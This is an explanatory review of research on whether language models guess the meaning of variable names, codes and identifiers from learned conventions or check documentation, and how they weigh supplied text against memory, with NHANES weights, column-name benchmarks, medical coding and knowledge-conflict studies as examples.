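# Prior knowledge versus documentation lookup in language models: when models guess domain conventions before checking sources

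## What does it mean for a model to guess instead of checking?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it also learns a lot about how people name things. For example, a column headed DOB usually holds dates of birth, and a "business day" in a contract usually excludes Saturdays and Sundays. People now give language models work that depends on what such names mean, like analysing a dataset or writing code that calls a company's software, and this work often comes with a document that defines them. The model can read that document first, or it can assume the usual meaning, which is often right, and never open the document.

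Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model learned in training and can produce without a document. It is named after the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that store it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which the model takes from text it receives during the task. Answering from memory is called recall, and answering from a source the model opened or received during the task is called retrieval, or lookup.

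A convention is the usual meaning or form of a name, abbreviation, code or function call in some field, and it is normally what a model recalls about a name. A local definition is the meaning that one dataset, contract, code base or community gives to a term, and it may differ from the convention. Documentation is any supplied source that fixes local definitions, such as a software manual or the definitions clause of a contract. For survey data, it is usually a codebook, which lists every variable (a column in the data) with its label and the values it can take. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) refers users to the codebook for all of this information in *Where do I get information about the names and meanings of variables?*, and adds that a survey codebook usually includes the wording of the question behind each variable.

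Many of the systems that do this work are agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools, for example to open files, run code or search. An agent's trace is the full record of its reasoning, tool calls and tool results on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the agent has finished. An agent may end its trace by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Checking whether an agent read the documentation requires the trace instead, because the answer may be correct even if the agent never opened the codebook.

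### Two kinds of weight in one survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses to estimate how common various diseases are. It combines interviews with a standardised physical examination in a mobile examination centre (MEC). Several of its column names contain the letters WT, a common abbreviation for weight, which in a health survey suggests body weight in kilograms.

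That reading is wrong for the names that begin with WT. In the official codebook for August 2021 to August 2023, CDC labels WTINT2YR "Full sample 2-year interview weight" and WTMEC2YR "Full sample 2-year MEC exam weight". Both are sampling weights, with values from about 4,600 into the hundreds of thousands. Body weight is in a different file, in a column named BMXWT, which CDC labels "Weight (kg)" and whose values run from 2.7 to 248.2. That file also has a column of comment codes named BMIWT, which a reader could easily mistake for body mass index or a second measure of weight. A code of 3, for instance, means the person was weighed in their own clothes.

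A sampling weight is roughly the number of people in the population whom one participant represents. CDC's *Weighting*, a tutorial for NHANES users, defines the base weight as the reciprocal of the chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 20,000 chance gets a base weight of 20,000. CDC then adjusts the weights to account for people who declined to take part and to match census totals. The weights matter because the survey deliberately oversamples some groups. In 2015–2016, non-Hispanic black people made up 21.4% of the interview sample before weighting and 11.9% after.

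Suppose an analyst, human or machine, assumes WTINT2YR is body weight and computes its average. The column exists and holds numbers, so the code runs. *Weighting*, a set of university course notes with the same title as CDC's tutorial, prints six records from the 2015–2016 file, including a 62-year-old with a value of about 134,671 and a 72-year-old with a value of about 11,252. The mean of the six is roughly 50,500, which is far too large to be a body weight in kilograms, so anyone who glances at the output will catch the mistake.

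Other versions of the same mistake leave no such sign, because the wrong results look reasonable. An analyst estimating how common high blood pressure is might mistake the survey weight WTMEC2YR for body weight. Body weight isn't needed for that calculation, so the analyst would ignore the column and count every participant once. CDC reports that in 2015–2016, 35.9% of adults had hypertension by the unweighted count, compared with 32.1% when properly weighted. Among Hispanic adults, the unweighted figure was 33.4% and the weighted one 23.1%. CDC made the comparison to show why weights matter, but misreading the column name would produce the same unweighted figures.

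The swap can also go in the other direction. The usual estimate of how common a condition is in the population is

$$\hat{p} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the sampling weight of person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that person has the condition and 0 otherwise. Put BMXWT in the place of $w_i$ and the formula still returns a percentage between 0 and 100. If the condition is obesity the percentage will generally come out too high, because heavier people now count for more. Imagine three adults of 60, 80 and 120 kilograms, each representing the same number of people, of whom only the heaviest is obese. The right answer is 33.3%. With body weight in the formula it is 120/260, or 46.2%.

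This mix-up is plausible because an analysis of body measures requires both files. SDAResources' *nhanes*, a teaching dataset for the statistics language R, merges the sampling weights from the demographics file with body weights in kilograms from the body measures file.

In NHANES, the names of sampling weights begin with WT and the name for body weight ends with it. Another CDC health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, reverses this pattern. CDC's *Summary Matrix of Calculated Variables (CV) in the 2023 Data File* lists body weight in kilograms as WTKG3, and its *Complex Sampling Weights and Preparing Module Data for Analysis* gives _LLCPWT as the sampling weight for the survey's core questions. The KG in WTKG3 is a strong hint, but only the documentation settles what WT means in each name.

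### When the guess is right

Whether a model looked is one matter, and whether the convention happens to match the local definition is another. Together they give four cases.

| | Convention matches the local definition | Convention differs from the local definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Model looked** | Right answer | Right answer, provided the model follows what it read |
| **Model did not look** | Right answer | Wrong answer |

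Three of the four cells can hold a right answer. The awkward one is at the bottom left, where the model answered correctly without opening the codebook. For example, a model that guesses from the letters alone that BMXWT means body weight gets the same answer as someone who reads the codebook. WTMEC2YR might be another example, depending on whose convention the model recalls. To a survey statistician, WT at the start of a variable name suggests a sampling weight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *LongDA* benchmark tests agents on NHANES and other surveys, think that GPT-5 often infers variable names before it consults the documentation.

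The more often a model's guesses are right, the weaker the evidence a correct answer gives that the model checked. Suppose a model looks up half its answers and is always right when it does, and otherwise guesses from a convention that holds for nine names in ten. Out of 100 answers, 50 are right because the model looked and 45 are right because it guessed correctly. Given a right answer, the chance that the model looked is 50 in 95, or about 53%, up from 50% before the answer was known. If the convention held for only one name in ten, that chance would be 50 in 55, or about 91%.

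A correct guess does the user no immediate harm and saves the time of opening a long file, but guessing can cause problems with the next dataset. Someone who has watched a model handle BMXWT correctly ten times can't tell from those answers whether it will open the codebook when a name has an unusual local meaning. Traces help with this, and OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* recommends scoring them on the ground that they explain an agent's successes and failures better than black-box evaluation does.

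### Noticing, finding and following

A wrong answer can also have several causes. A model that treats WTINT2YR as body weight may never have suspected that the name needed a definition, may have searched the codebook and missed the entry, or may have read the entry and still used the everyday meaning. These are failures of three different abilities, but they all produce the same number.

Before looking up a definition, a model has to notice that it may need one, which is harder when the name is familiar. The NHANES column SDMVSTRA, which CDC labels a masked variance pseudo-stratum, has such an opaque name that a human reader is very likely to check the codebook. A reader is less likely to look up WT because it already seems to mean something.

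An agent may have to read more than one page to find the definition it needs. The codebook entry for WTMEC2YR gives its label and range but no rule for choosing it over WTINT2YR. CDC explains in the tutorial that analysts should use the weight for whichever variable came from the smallest group of respondents. Of the 11,933 participants in 2021–2023, only 8,860 had the examination, so an analysis that involves body weight should use the examination weight, WTMEC2YR. CDC repeats the advice in the notes to the body measures file. An agent that searched only the demographics codebook for "WT" would learn that both columns are sampling weights and could still pick the wrong one.

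The model then has to follow what it has read, but Augenstein notes that models often ignore supplied text when it contradicts their memory, a contradiction known as a knowledge conflict.

A test can isolate these abilities or combine them. If the tester pastes the codebook entry into the question, the test measures only whether the model follows it. If the instructions tell an agent to consult the documentation, the agent must still find the right passage, but it doesn't have to notice that it needs to look. A test requires all three abilities only when the codebook is in a folder and nobody mentions that it matters, as is the case in much real work. A high score with the pasted entry is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform when the codebook is in a folder.

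### Neither invention nor misreading

A model's false statements are commonly called hallucinations, but the definition of the term has shifted. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces the usual division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to 2023 work by Ji and colleagues on tasks with a single source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicted the source, and an extrinsic one could not be verified from it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, adapts the terms to models that write freely. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's input. Extrinsic hallucinations often arise when the model tries to fill a gap in its knowledge.

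Acting on a convention differs from both invention and misreading. A model invents if it cites an NHANES column that no file contains, and misreads if it opens the entry for WTMEC2YR and reports it as the interview weight. A model that takes WT for body weight without looking is relying on a reading that a great deal of training text supports and that nothing in its input contradicts until it opens the codebook. A model that invents should admit that it does not know, but one that guesses from convention may know its field well and read accurately, and first needs to open the file.

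The borders are not perfectly sharp. NHANES codebooks are public, so a model may well have seen the true meaning of WTINT2YR in training, in which case its error conflicts with part of what it learned. A company's private database is a clearer example. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* describes the newer intrinsic category as covering answers without support in information "explicitly provided at inference time", and it is debatable whether a codebook counts as provided if it is in the agent's folder but the agent never opened it.

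## How well do models guess what variable names and codes mean?

The most direct measurements of how well models guess use column names. Researchers give a model an abbreviated name such as SAL, without the data dictionary, and ask for the full English phrase.

### Column names without a dictionary

*NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Amazon, introduced the task of expanding abbreviated column names, using 9,218 names from tables that San Francisco, Chicago and Los Angeles publish as open data. The task needs pairs of short and full names, which seldom occur together in one table, so the researchers worked backwards from full names. For the training data, a program could shorten a name by looking up a common abbreviation (txn for transaction), keeping the first few letters, or removing vowels and then consonants, so "abbreviation" might become abbr, abbrvtn or abrv.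 For the test data, fifteen annotators supplied the pairs after reading each table's description and a sample of its values.

The annotators discarded any name that was still unclear to them. The benchmark therefore leaves out the names for which readers most need a codebook, and models probably score higher on it than they would on a complete table.

Cai, Sheen and Doan (2025) note in *Columbo*, a later study of the same task, that GPT-4 produced exactly the expected phrase for 69.3% of the names, compared with 43.4% for people. The best model in *NameGuess* reached only 54.7% on the 10% of names whose short forms differed most from the full ones. Exact matching is so strict that a person who writes "photo credit" where the answer key has "picture credit" scores nothing, so the human figure in particular may reflect wording as much as understanding.

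Cai, Sheen and Doan changed the scoring to accept any equivalent phrase, using lists of synonyms they wrote. They also thought that many of the *NameGuess* abbreviations were unrealistic, such as "r" for "area" and "mmj" for "medical", so they added four datasets with short names chosen by the tables' creators. Two came from companies, one in finance and one covering academic data. The others were a version of AdventureWorks, a sample business database from Microsoft, and a set of tables from the Environmental Data Initiative (EDI), an online repository for environmental science.

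They then ran *NameGuess* on all five datasets with GPT-4o (August 2024 version). This basic method gives the model a few worked examples and ten column names at a time, but not the table's name. The table below shows the percentage of names that GPT-4o expanded correctly with NameGuess and with Columbo, their own system.

| Dataset | Columns | Basic method, exact match | Basic method, synonyms accepted | Columbo, column names only | Columbo, full |
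|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City open data | 9,196 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Finance company | 443 | 54.4 | 73.8 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| Academic data | 1,563 | 50.6 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 92.2 |
| AdventureWorks | 825 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 93.3 |
| Environmental science | 3,830 | 52.5 | 65.3 | 87.1 | 90.7 |

Accepting synonyms raised scores by 8 to 19 points, so the older scoring method had marked many good answers wrong. Even with synonyms accepted, the basic method scored higher on the city data (81.5%) than on the company and science data (63.2% to 73.8%).

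### What context adds to a guess

Columbo works in three steps, all with the same model and no dictionary:

1. It sends the model the table layouts in batches of 30, asks it to group related tables, and gets a short summary of each table and each group.
2. It asks the model to expand ten column names at a time. The prompt includes the table's name, the names and summaries of up to 100 related tables, and nine rules, such as leaving numbers alone and adding no extra words. The model has to split each name into pieces, expand each piece and join the results, so eSal becomes "e" and "Sal", then "employee salary".
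3. It collects every piece that received more than one expansion across the dataset, such as dt read as both "date" and "data". It asks the model whether the piece should have a single meaning and, if so, applies that meaning everywhere. It skips single letters, because "e" can stand for "employee" in one column and "electronic" in another.

A table's name can be enough to clarify an ambiguous column name. A model given only the column name RUSS_CD may expand it to "Russian code". If the model is also given the table name, RUSSELL_INDEX, it can infer that the column holds a Russell code.

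This context added about 23 points on the academic data and 20 on AdventureWorks, but less than 4 on the other three datasets. On the environmental data, most of the gain came from the instructions. When Cai and colleagues removed only the nine rules, the score fell from 90.7% to 63.6%, slightly below the basic method. The example rules they give concern the form of the answer and contain no facts about ecology. So GPT-4o probably knew many of the names it seemed to get wrong under the basic method, and lost marks for adding words or changing their order.

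Columbo still guesses, however. Table names and neighbouring columns narrow the choice, but no source confirms the answer, and more context would not help with some names. In the environmental table name 2006_JD_SnowShrub, for example, JD refers to the person who uploaded the data. GPT-4o expanded only about 62% of the table names in that collection correctly, and giving it the correct full names of all the columns improved this by less than a percentage point.

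Cai, Menon and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in their paper on *TACO*, a system that writes column descriptions. A model read wt, the abbreviation that also causes trouble in NHANES, as "witness" in the column wt_species_code and as "weight" in wt_stake, although it should mean the same thing in both. They also examined five large company datasets. More than 40% of the columns had abbreviations that were hard to interpret, and over 95% had no description, so an agent looking up a column name would usually have found nothing to read.

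Chowdhury, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues at IBM tested Llama-3.3-70B on three sets of column names in *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026). With their own prompting method, the model correctly expanded 82.6% and 70.7% of the names in two English-language customer databases, but 51.9% in tables from SAP, business software whose column names abbreviate German phrases. The German answers are demanding. For example, the expected expansion of vbeln means "sales document number of a CAS contact", which is more specific than the five letters suggest.

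These results come from models that were already dated when the papers appeared. *TACO* (June 2026) mainly used GPT-4o. *Polaris* (Cai, Phan and Doan, August 2026) still relied on Columbo to expand names and called it state of the art, though two of the three had also built Columbo. Stronger models probably score higher on the same names, but they are no better able to tell who initials such as JD refer to.

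### What a cryptic name costs

A wrong expansion matters when somebody uses the column. Zhang and colleagues replaced full column names with abbreviations in three existing tests and measured the loss:

- In text-to-SQL, where a model turns an English question into a database query in the language SQL, the share of queries that matched the reference fell from 66.6% to 56.1%.
- In a test of finding related columns in different tables from their names, the share of true matches found fell from 100% to 59.5%.
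- In answering questions about a single table, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.5%.

The loss on table questions is probably the smallest because the model can see the values. A column of city names is easy to recognise whatever its heading.

Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, studied the effect on database queries in more detail. They collected nine real databases that earlier benchmarks had not used, including wildlife records from US national parks, vehicle safety data, New York school results and an SAP training database. For these they wrote 503 questions, each with a correct query. They sorted table and column names into three levels of what they call naturalness:

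- **Regular** names consist of complete English words or very common acronyms, like service_name or ID.
- **Low** names use abbreviations that a non-expert can usually work out without documentation, like AccountChk.
- **Least** names are ones that a non-expert cannot work out, so that somebody has to consult the documentation. ADALab, the authors' research group, gives the example of an SAP table called ADOC, which holds the invoice history.

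Luoma and Kumar then made three extra versions of each database, one for each level. For example, a column originally called VegHeight became vegetation_height in the Regular version, stayed VegHeight in the Low version, and became VgHt in the Least version. The data and the questions stayed the same, so a difference in results between versions shows the effect of the names. Each model received a list of all the tables and columns with their data types, but no descriptions, and had to write the query.

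Their main measure is the share of the necessary names that appear in the model's query:

$$\frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|}$$

where $G$ is the set of table and column names in the correct query and $P$ is the set in the model's query. If a question requires four names and the model uses three of them, it scores 0.75, whatever else is in the query.

This share dropped by about 20% when the names changed to the Least level, and the drop was similar for every model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Changing the names from Regular to Low had much less effect. Abbreviation therefore does little harm while the words are still recognisable, and most of the drop comes from Least names, which by definition require documentation.

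Luoma and Kumar also calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation from −1 to 1, between the proportion of Least names in a query and whether the query gave the right result. It ranged from −0.15 to −0.22 depending on the model. These correlations are fairly weak, perhaps partly because the model chooses from a list, so it can sometimes find the right column by elimination without understanding its name. Luoma and Kumar acknowledge that other factors matter too.

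Luoma and Kumar ran an automatic classifier, which was right about 89% of the time, on more than 22,000 real database layouts. In about a third of them, it classified at least one name in ten at the Least level.

Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when column names are abbreviated. In *EGREFINE*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B in three text-to-SQL systems on a standard set of database questions, with full and with abbreviated column names. Abbreviation lowered the share of correct results by 1.9, 3.7 or 4.2 points, depending on the system. The loss in *NameGuess* was more than 10 points on a related set of questions, but that test used a much older model and stricter scoring, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

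Wang and colleagues also let the model replace unclear column names with its own, without checking them. This is roughly what happens when someone asks a model to write a missing data dictionary. Compared with the abbreviated names, accuracy rose by 1.5 points in one system but fell by 0.9 and 2.4 points in the other two. A wrong name misleads the model in every later query that uses the column, whereas an obscure abbreviation leaves the meaning open. When the researchers kept only the new names that improved results on queries with known answers, all three systems did better than with the abbreviations.

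Column descriptions help most where column names are least informative. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) cites a study in which adding descriptions improved text-to-SQL accuracy by over 20% on columns with uninformative names. Ordinary words can be uninformative too. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a chemistry database in which a column called "label" records whether a compound causes cancer. The model's query about carcinogenic compounds was wrong until the column was renamed carcinogenic_flag and the table was given a clearer name.

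### Exact names and codes from memory

A model's expansion of an abbreviation can be slightly off and still be useful. But when a model requests data or fills in a form, it has to get dataset identifiers and billing codes exactly right, and a good sense of the convention may not be enough.

CMIP6 is an international archive of climate simulations. A dataset identifier such as cmip6.CMIP.AWI.AWI-CM-1-1-MR.historical.r1i1p1f1.Omon.tos specifies the institute, climate model, experiment, run and variable, among other things, and each part must come from a fixed vocabulary. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in four agent systems that the group built for climate and environmental data between 2023 and 2026. When an agent lacked the exact name of a climate model or run, it made up a plausible one. This happened often enough that the group added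 a validation layer, which checks every proposed identifier against the archive's live vocabulary.

These identifiers are easy to make up because they follow a regular pattern. Anyone who has seen r1i1p1f1 can write r7i1p1f1, but that dataset exists only if somebody ran the simulation and archived it. The agent can follow the naming convention but has no list of which datasets exist. The same thing happened with references in one literature review that the group audited, where 7 of the 21 digital object identifiers (DOIs) that an agent cited had never appeared in any of its search results.

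Another of their cases involves a name that is real but does not work locally. In one data pipeline, total precipitation has three names and two units. The data store has nothing under the short name the model guesses, so the agent must request two components and add them. An older helper function still lists that name, and an intermediate file uses it with a different unit. The tool's documentation has warnings about this in four places, but agents still make mistakes in both directions.

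An agent can also get the unit wrong after carefully reading the file's description. In one climate model's precipitation files, the description gives the wrong unit. The group's code applies a correction that someone worked out by hand and explained in a comment. The code's history contains two earlier interpretations that contradict each other.

Kuznetsov and colleagues collected these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, and they warn readers not to infer rates from them. Invented identifiers were frequent enough to justify a permanent check, but we can't tell from this catalogue whether they occurred in one request in five or one in five hundred.

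Medical coding poses the same problem on a larger scale. Hospitals and insurers in the United States record diagnoses with ICD-10-CM codes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that there are 74,719 of these codes, and that clinicians may memorise the common ones but have no logical pattern for working out the rest. The codes do have some structure, such as the G47 prefix for sleep disorders, but a reader could not work out from it that obstructive sleep apnoea is G47.33.

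*Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) cites an early benchmark by Soroush and colleagues whose title states its conclusion: *Large language models are poor medical coders*. Lee and Lindsey found that models' knowledge of medical codes is too rudimentary for them to tell fake codes from valid ones, according to *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025). A model with this weakness cannot catch the codes it invents by rereading them. Because models tend to invent codes when they write them directly, the system in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) has the model describe each procedure in words and then searches a catalogue for the matching code.

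When a model can look up codes, it has to choose the right one rather than remember it. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* tested 33 models on a primary care classification, giving each one results from a code search engine. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing codes, 28 models scored above 0.8 and 10 of them scored above 0.85. The risk of invented codes fell to almost zero in most models. Models still made some wrong choices, since they can pick a valid code that does not fit the patient.

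*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 coding one hospital record with the coding manual available. The agent looked up colitis, appendicitis and sleep apnoea in the alphabetical index. It also opened the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, under which hospital coders must treat conditions joined by "vs" as confirmed. After 14 tool calls and 80 seconds, it had found both codes that the human annotators had assigned.

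The agent also added G47.33 for sleep apnoea, which counted as an error because the annotators had left out conditions that appeared only in the patient's medical history and that nobody had actively managed during the stay. The paper calls the agent's choice defensible under the usual conventions for hospital coding. The code was valid, and the disagreement was about a local rule for when to use it.

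### Common conventions, rare ones and hidden errors

Models do better on common conventions because they may have seen a standard abbreviation explained thousands of times but never seen a company's private one explained. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary text often contains an abbreviation next to its full form, for example in brackets, while the short and full versions of a column name rarely appear in the same table. When a model meets a private abbreviation, it is likely to choose a common word that fits the letters, as with "Russian" for RUSS.

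The five datasets in *Columbo* fit this explanation but do not prove it, and Cai, Sheen and Doan offer it as speculation. AdventureWorks and the environmental tables are both available online, so the comparison is not simply between data that models have and have not seen. With full context, GPT-4o did better on the company and science data than on the city data, which *Columbo* attributes to the artificial abbreviations in the city set. Llama-3.3-70B got almost half of SAP's column names wrong even though their documentation is public, so publication alone does not ensure correct guesses. These scores also do not separate the effect of how often an abbreviation appears in training text from the effect of how hard it is to decode from its letters.

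A high average can also give users too much confidence. Take a model that reads 92% of column names correctly, which is about what Columbo achieved on the academic data, and assume for simplicity that its errors are independent. For an analysis that uses five columns, the chance that all five readings are right is

$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

so about one analysis in three would involve a misread column. A reviewer who checked ten randomly chosen names against the dictionary would find no mistake 43% of the time, and might reasonably conclude that the model could be trusted with the rest.

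In practice, the errors are harder to find than this calculation suggests, because a wrong reading usually makes sense. "Russian code", for example, is a plausible column name. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe a program that sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity database in the wrong order for more than two years, so its species lists came from the wrong part of the planet. The results repeatedly passed casual review. When a deep-sea fish appeared in an answer about an inland garden, the language model that wrote the answer explained the fish as a sign that the sea was nearby.

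Asking a model twice is not a reliable check either, because it can give the same wrong answer both times. In the German SAP test, Chowdhury and colleagues compared two prompting systems that both used Llama-3.3-70B. Each expanded 96 of the 185 names correctly, but they gave the same wrong expansion for 37 names. They agreed on the right answer for at most 96 names, so at least 28% of the answers they agreed on (37 of at most 133) were wrong.

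## When documentation contradicts memory, which does a model follow?

A model that guesses what a column name means relies only on its memory. If the prompt includes the data dictionary, the model has a second source, which may contradict its memory. Researchers test which source a model follows by putting text that contradicts its memory directly in the prompt.

Most of these tests use facts about the world, like capital cities and film directors, where a model may be right to follow its memory over the text. A codebook, however, defines what its own column names mean. It can contain mistakes, like the wrong unit in the climate files, but there is rarely a good reason for a model to override it. Tests that change a definition therefore resemble documentation lookup more closely than tests that change a fact do.

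### Redefining π

The best-known test is Redefine, one of 11 winning entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. A typical item tells the model to redefine π as 462, then asks for the first digit of π. The two possible answers are 4, which follows the new definition, and 3, which follows the usual one. The set has 1,244 such items, and human checkers agreed with the answer key on every item they sampled.

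The model does not write out an answer. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to each option as the next piece of text and rescales the two so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{new meaning}) = \frac{p_4}{p_4 + p_3}$$

If a model gives 2% to "4" and 6% to "3", with the rest spread over other continuations, the result is 25% and the answer counts as wrong. A model that picks at random gets half the items right.

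In every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, but more than half of the largest scored at chance or below, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly and so relied less on the prompt.

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) applied the idea to code. Each Python program in its test starts with a line that swaps two built-in functions, for example `len, print = print, len`. After that line, the correct way to print the length of x is `len(print(x))`. Models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`, which is wrong after the swap.

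Most models in the contest had been trained only to predict text, and the contest's other tasks gave mixed evidence on whether extra training to follow instructions would help. In one task, models had to copy a sentence exactly, including its typing errors, and performance fell more steeply with size in two model series that had this extra training. In another, models had to give a saying with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", and GPT-4 scored below chance.

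By 2026 the strongest models had largely solved Redefine. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) gave the same 1,244 items to three current models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. When Wu and Xiao removed the redefinitions, both GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of items, which shows that one sentence in the prompt was enough to override a convention the models had learned.

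The DeepSeek result is much weaker, with about 460 wrong answers where random choice between the two options would give about 620. Users therefore can't assume that every current model will follow a definition just because it is in the prompt.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Pitfalls of Scale* by redefining well-known constants and units of measure, at several levels of difficulty and with three levels of question. Some redefinitions give π a new value, while others swap it with another constant, such as φ, the golden ratio. A swap is harder because the model has to replace one memorised value with another.

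As models got larger, their accuracy fell and they became more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt style and answer format affected the results, but Stringli and colleagues found that neither stopped models from falling back on memorised values. Wu and Xiao's retest used the older items, which ask for one simple step, so GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score does not show that it would also handle the harder redefinitions.

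### Swapped names and rewritten passages

Two well-known early studies of conflicting facts reached opposite conclusions. The first, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), used questions that came with a passage containing the answer. A program replaced the answer's name throughout the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

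The main model was T5, trained to answer questions from passages. For questions it answered correctly with the original passage, the memorisation ratio measured how often it gave the old answer, as a share of all its old and new answers. The ratio was 29.5% for questions from the model's own training set, but only 1.5% for questions whose answers never appeared in that set. Much of the tendency to repeat old answers therefore came from training on those same questions, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how a model handles conventions it has only picked up from general training text.

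Model size also affected this ratio, which rose on the training questions from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

The ratio also leaves out cases where the model gives neither answer, apparently because of the conflict. When a passage was altered to give "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (Spanish for "the crazy chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers from ordinary name swaps, and nearly half were inventions that did not appear in the passage.

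How often a model follows a passage over its memory depends partly on its training. Models trained on poorly matched passages, which often lacked the answer, relied more on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped names gave themselves away. If a program replaces "Washington D.C." with "London", the passage says that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT read that sentence and still answered Washington D.C. So they had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch, in four steps:

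1. They asked a model a question without any documents and recorded its answer and its supporting explanation.
2. They chose a different answer, and ChatGPT wrote a fluent passage in support of it.
3. A second program checked that each text really supported its answer.
4. They showed the model its own explanation and dropped the question if its answer changed, since its memory was evidently not firm.

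The model then chose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". Models mostly kept their original answer when the passage had swapped names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. With the fluent passages, the same models mostly gave the new answer, even when it was absurd. One passage made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website as proof.

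The result changed again when the prompt also contained text that agreed with the model's memory. The table shows how often four of the eight models kept their original answer on questions about people, places and works, excluding "uncertain" replies.

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against memory | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% | 49.5% |
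| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% | 75.7% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% | 87.7% |

A single passage supporting the model's remembered answer had a large effect. GPT-4 kept that answer about half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. An agent's working folder could easily contain similar support for a wrong convention the model remembers, such as an old code comment or an outdated instruction file. The agent might then keep the wrong convention even after reading the correct codebook entry.

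Passage order affected some models but not others. Given one passage supporting its original answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B kept that answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. For GPT-4, the difference was less than two percentage points.

Text can also displace a model's memory without contradicting it. Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage alongside questions for which they already had a firm answer from memory. Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time, while ChatGPT mostly replied that it was uncertain. An agent that opens the wrong page of a manual could therefore do worse than one that opens nothing.

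### Does fluent text explain the difference?

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the studies seem to disagree because they tested different situations. If a model sees only a contradicting document, the document's coherence matters most. If the model also weighs its own answer, its choice depends on how well it knows the fact. If the task tells the model which source to use, that instruction determines which one it follows.

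On this account, Longpre's and Xie's results differ because swapped names make a passage incoherent. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the paper's experiments never vary coherence, so they do not test that part. The paper's false documents are also single sentences, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the real director was Gus Trikonis). Jeripity Venkata also credits Longpre with finding that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but a single rate is misleading because Longpre and colleagues got 29.5% on one set of questions and 1.5% on another.

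Four of the five models accepted false claims given as single sentences at least 94% of the time, for both obscure and famous facts, so a false claim doesn't need a fluent, well-argued passage around it to be accepted. This fits a narrower explanation, that models resist when the surrounding text reveals the swap. For example, a mention of the Washington Monument is a clue that London is wrong, but a single sentence about a film director contains no such clue.

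The best evidence for this is still Xie's comparison, which tested the same models on both kinds of text. But the texts differed in more than coherence, because the rewritten passages also include arguments for their answers.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, come closer to a direct test. They gave 31 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence false claim such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the corresponding question. Then they replaced the sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (word fragments) that elaborated on the same claim. Every model followed the passage more often than the single sentence, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57).

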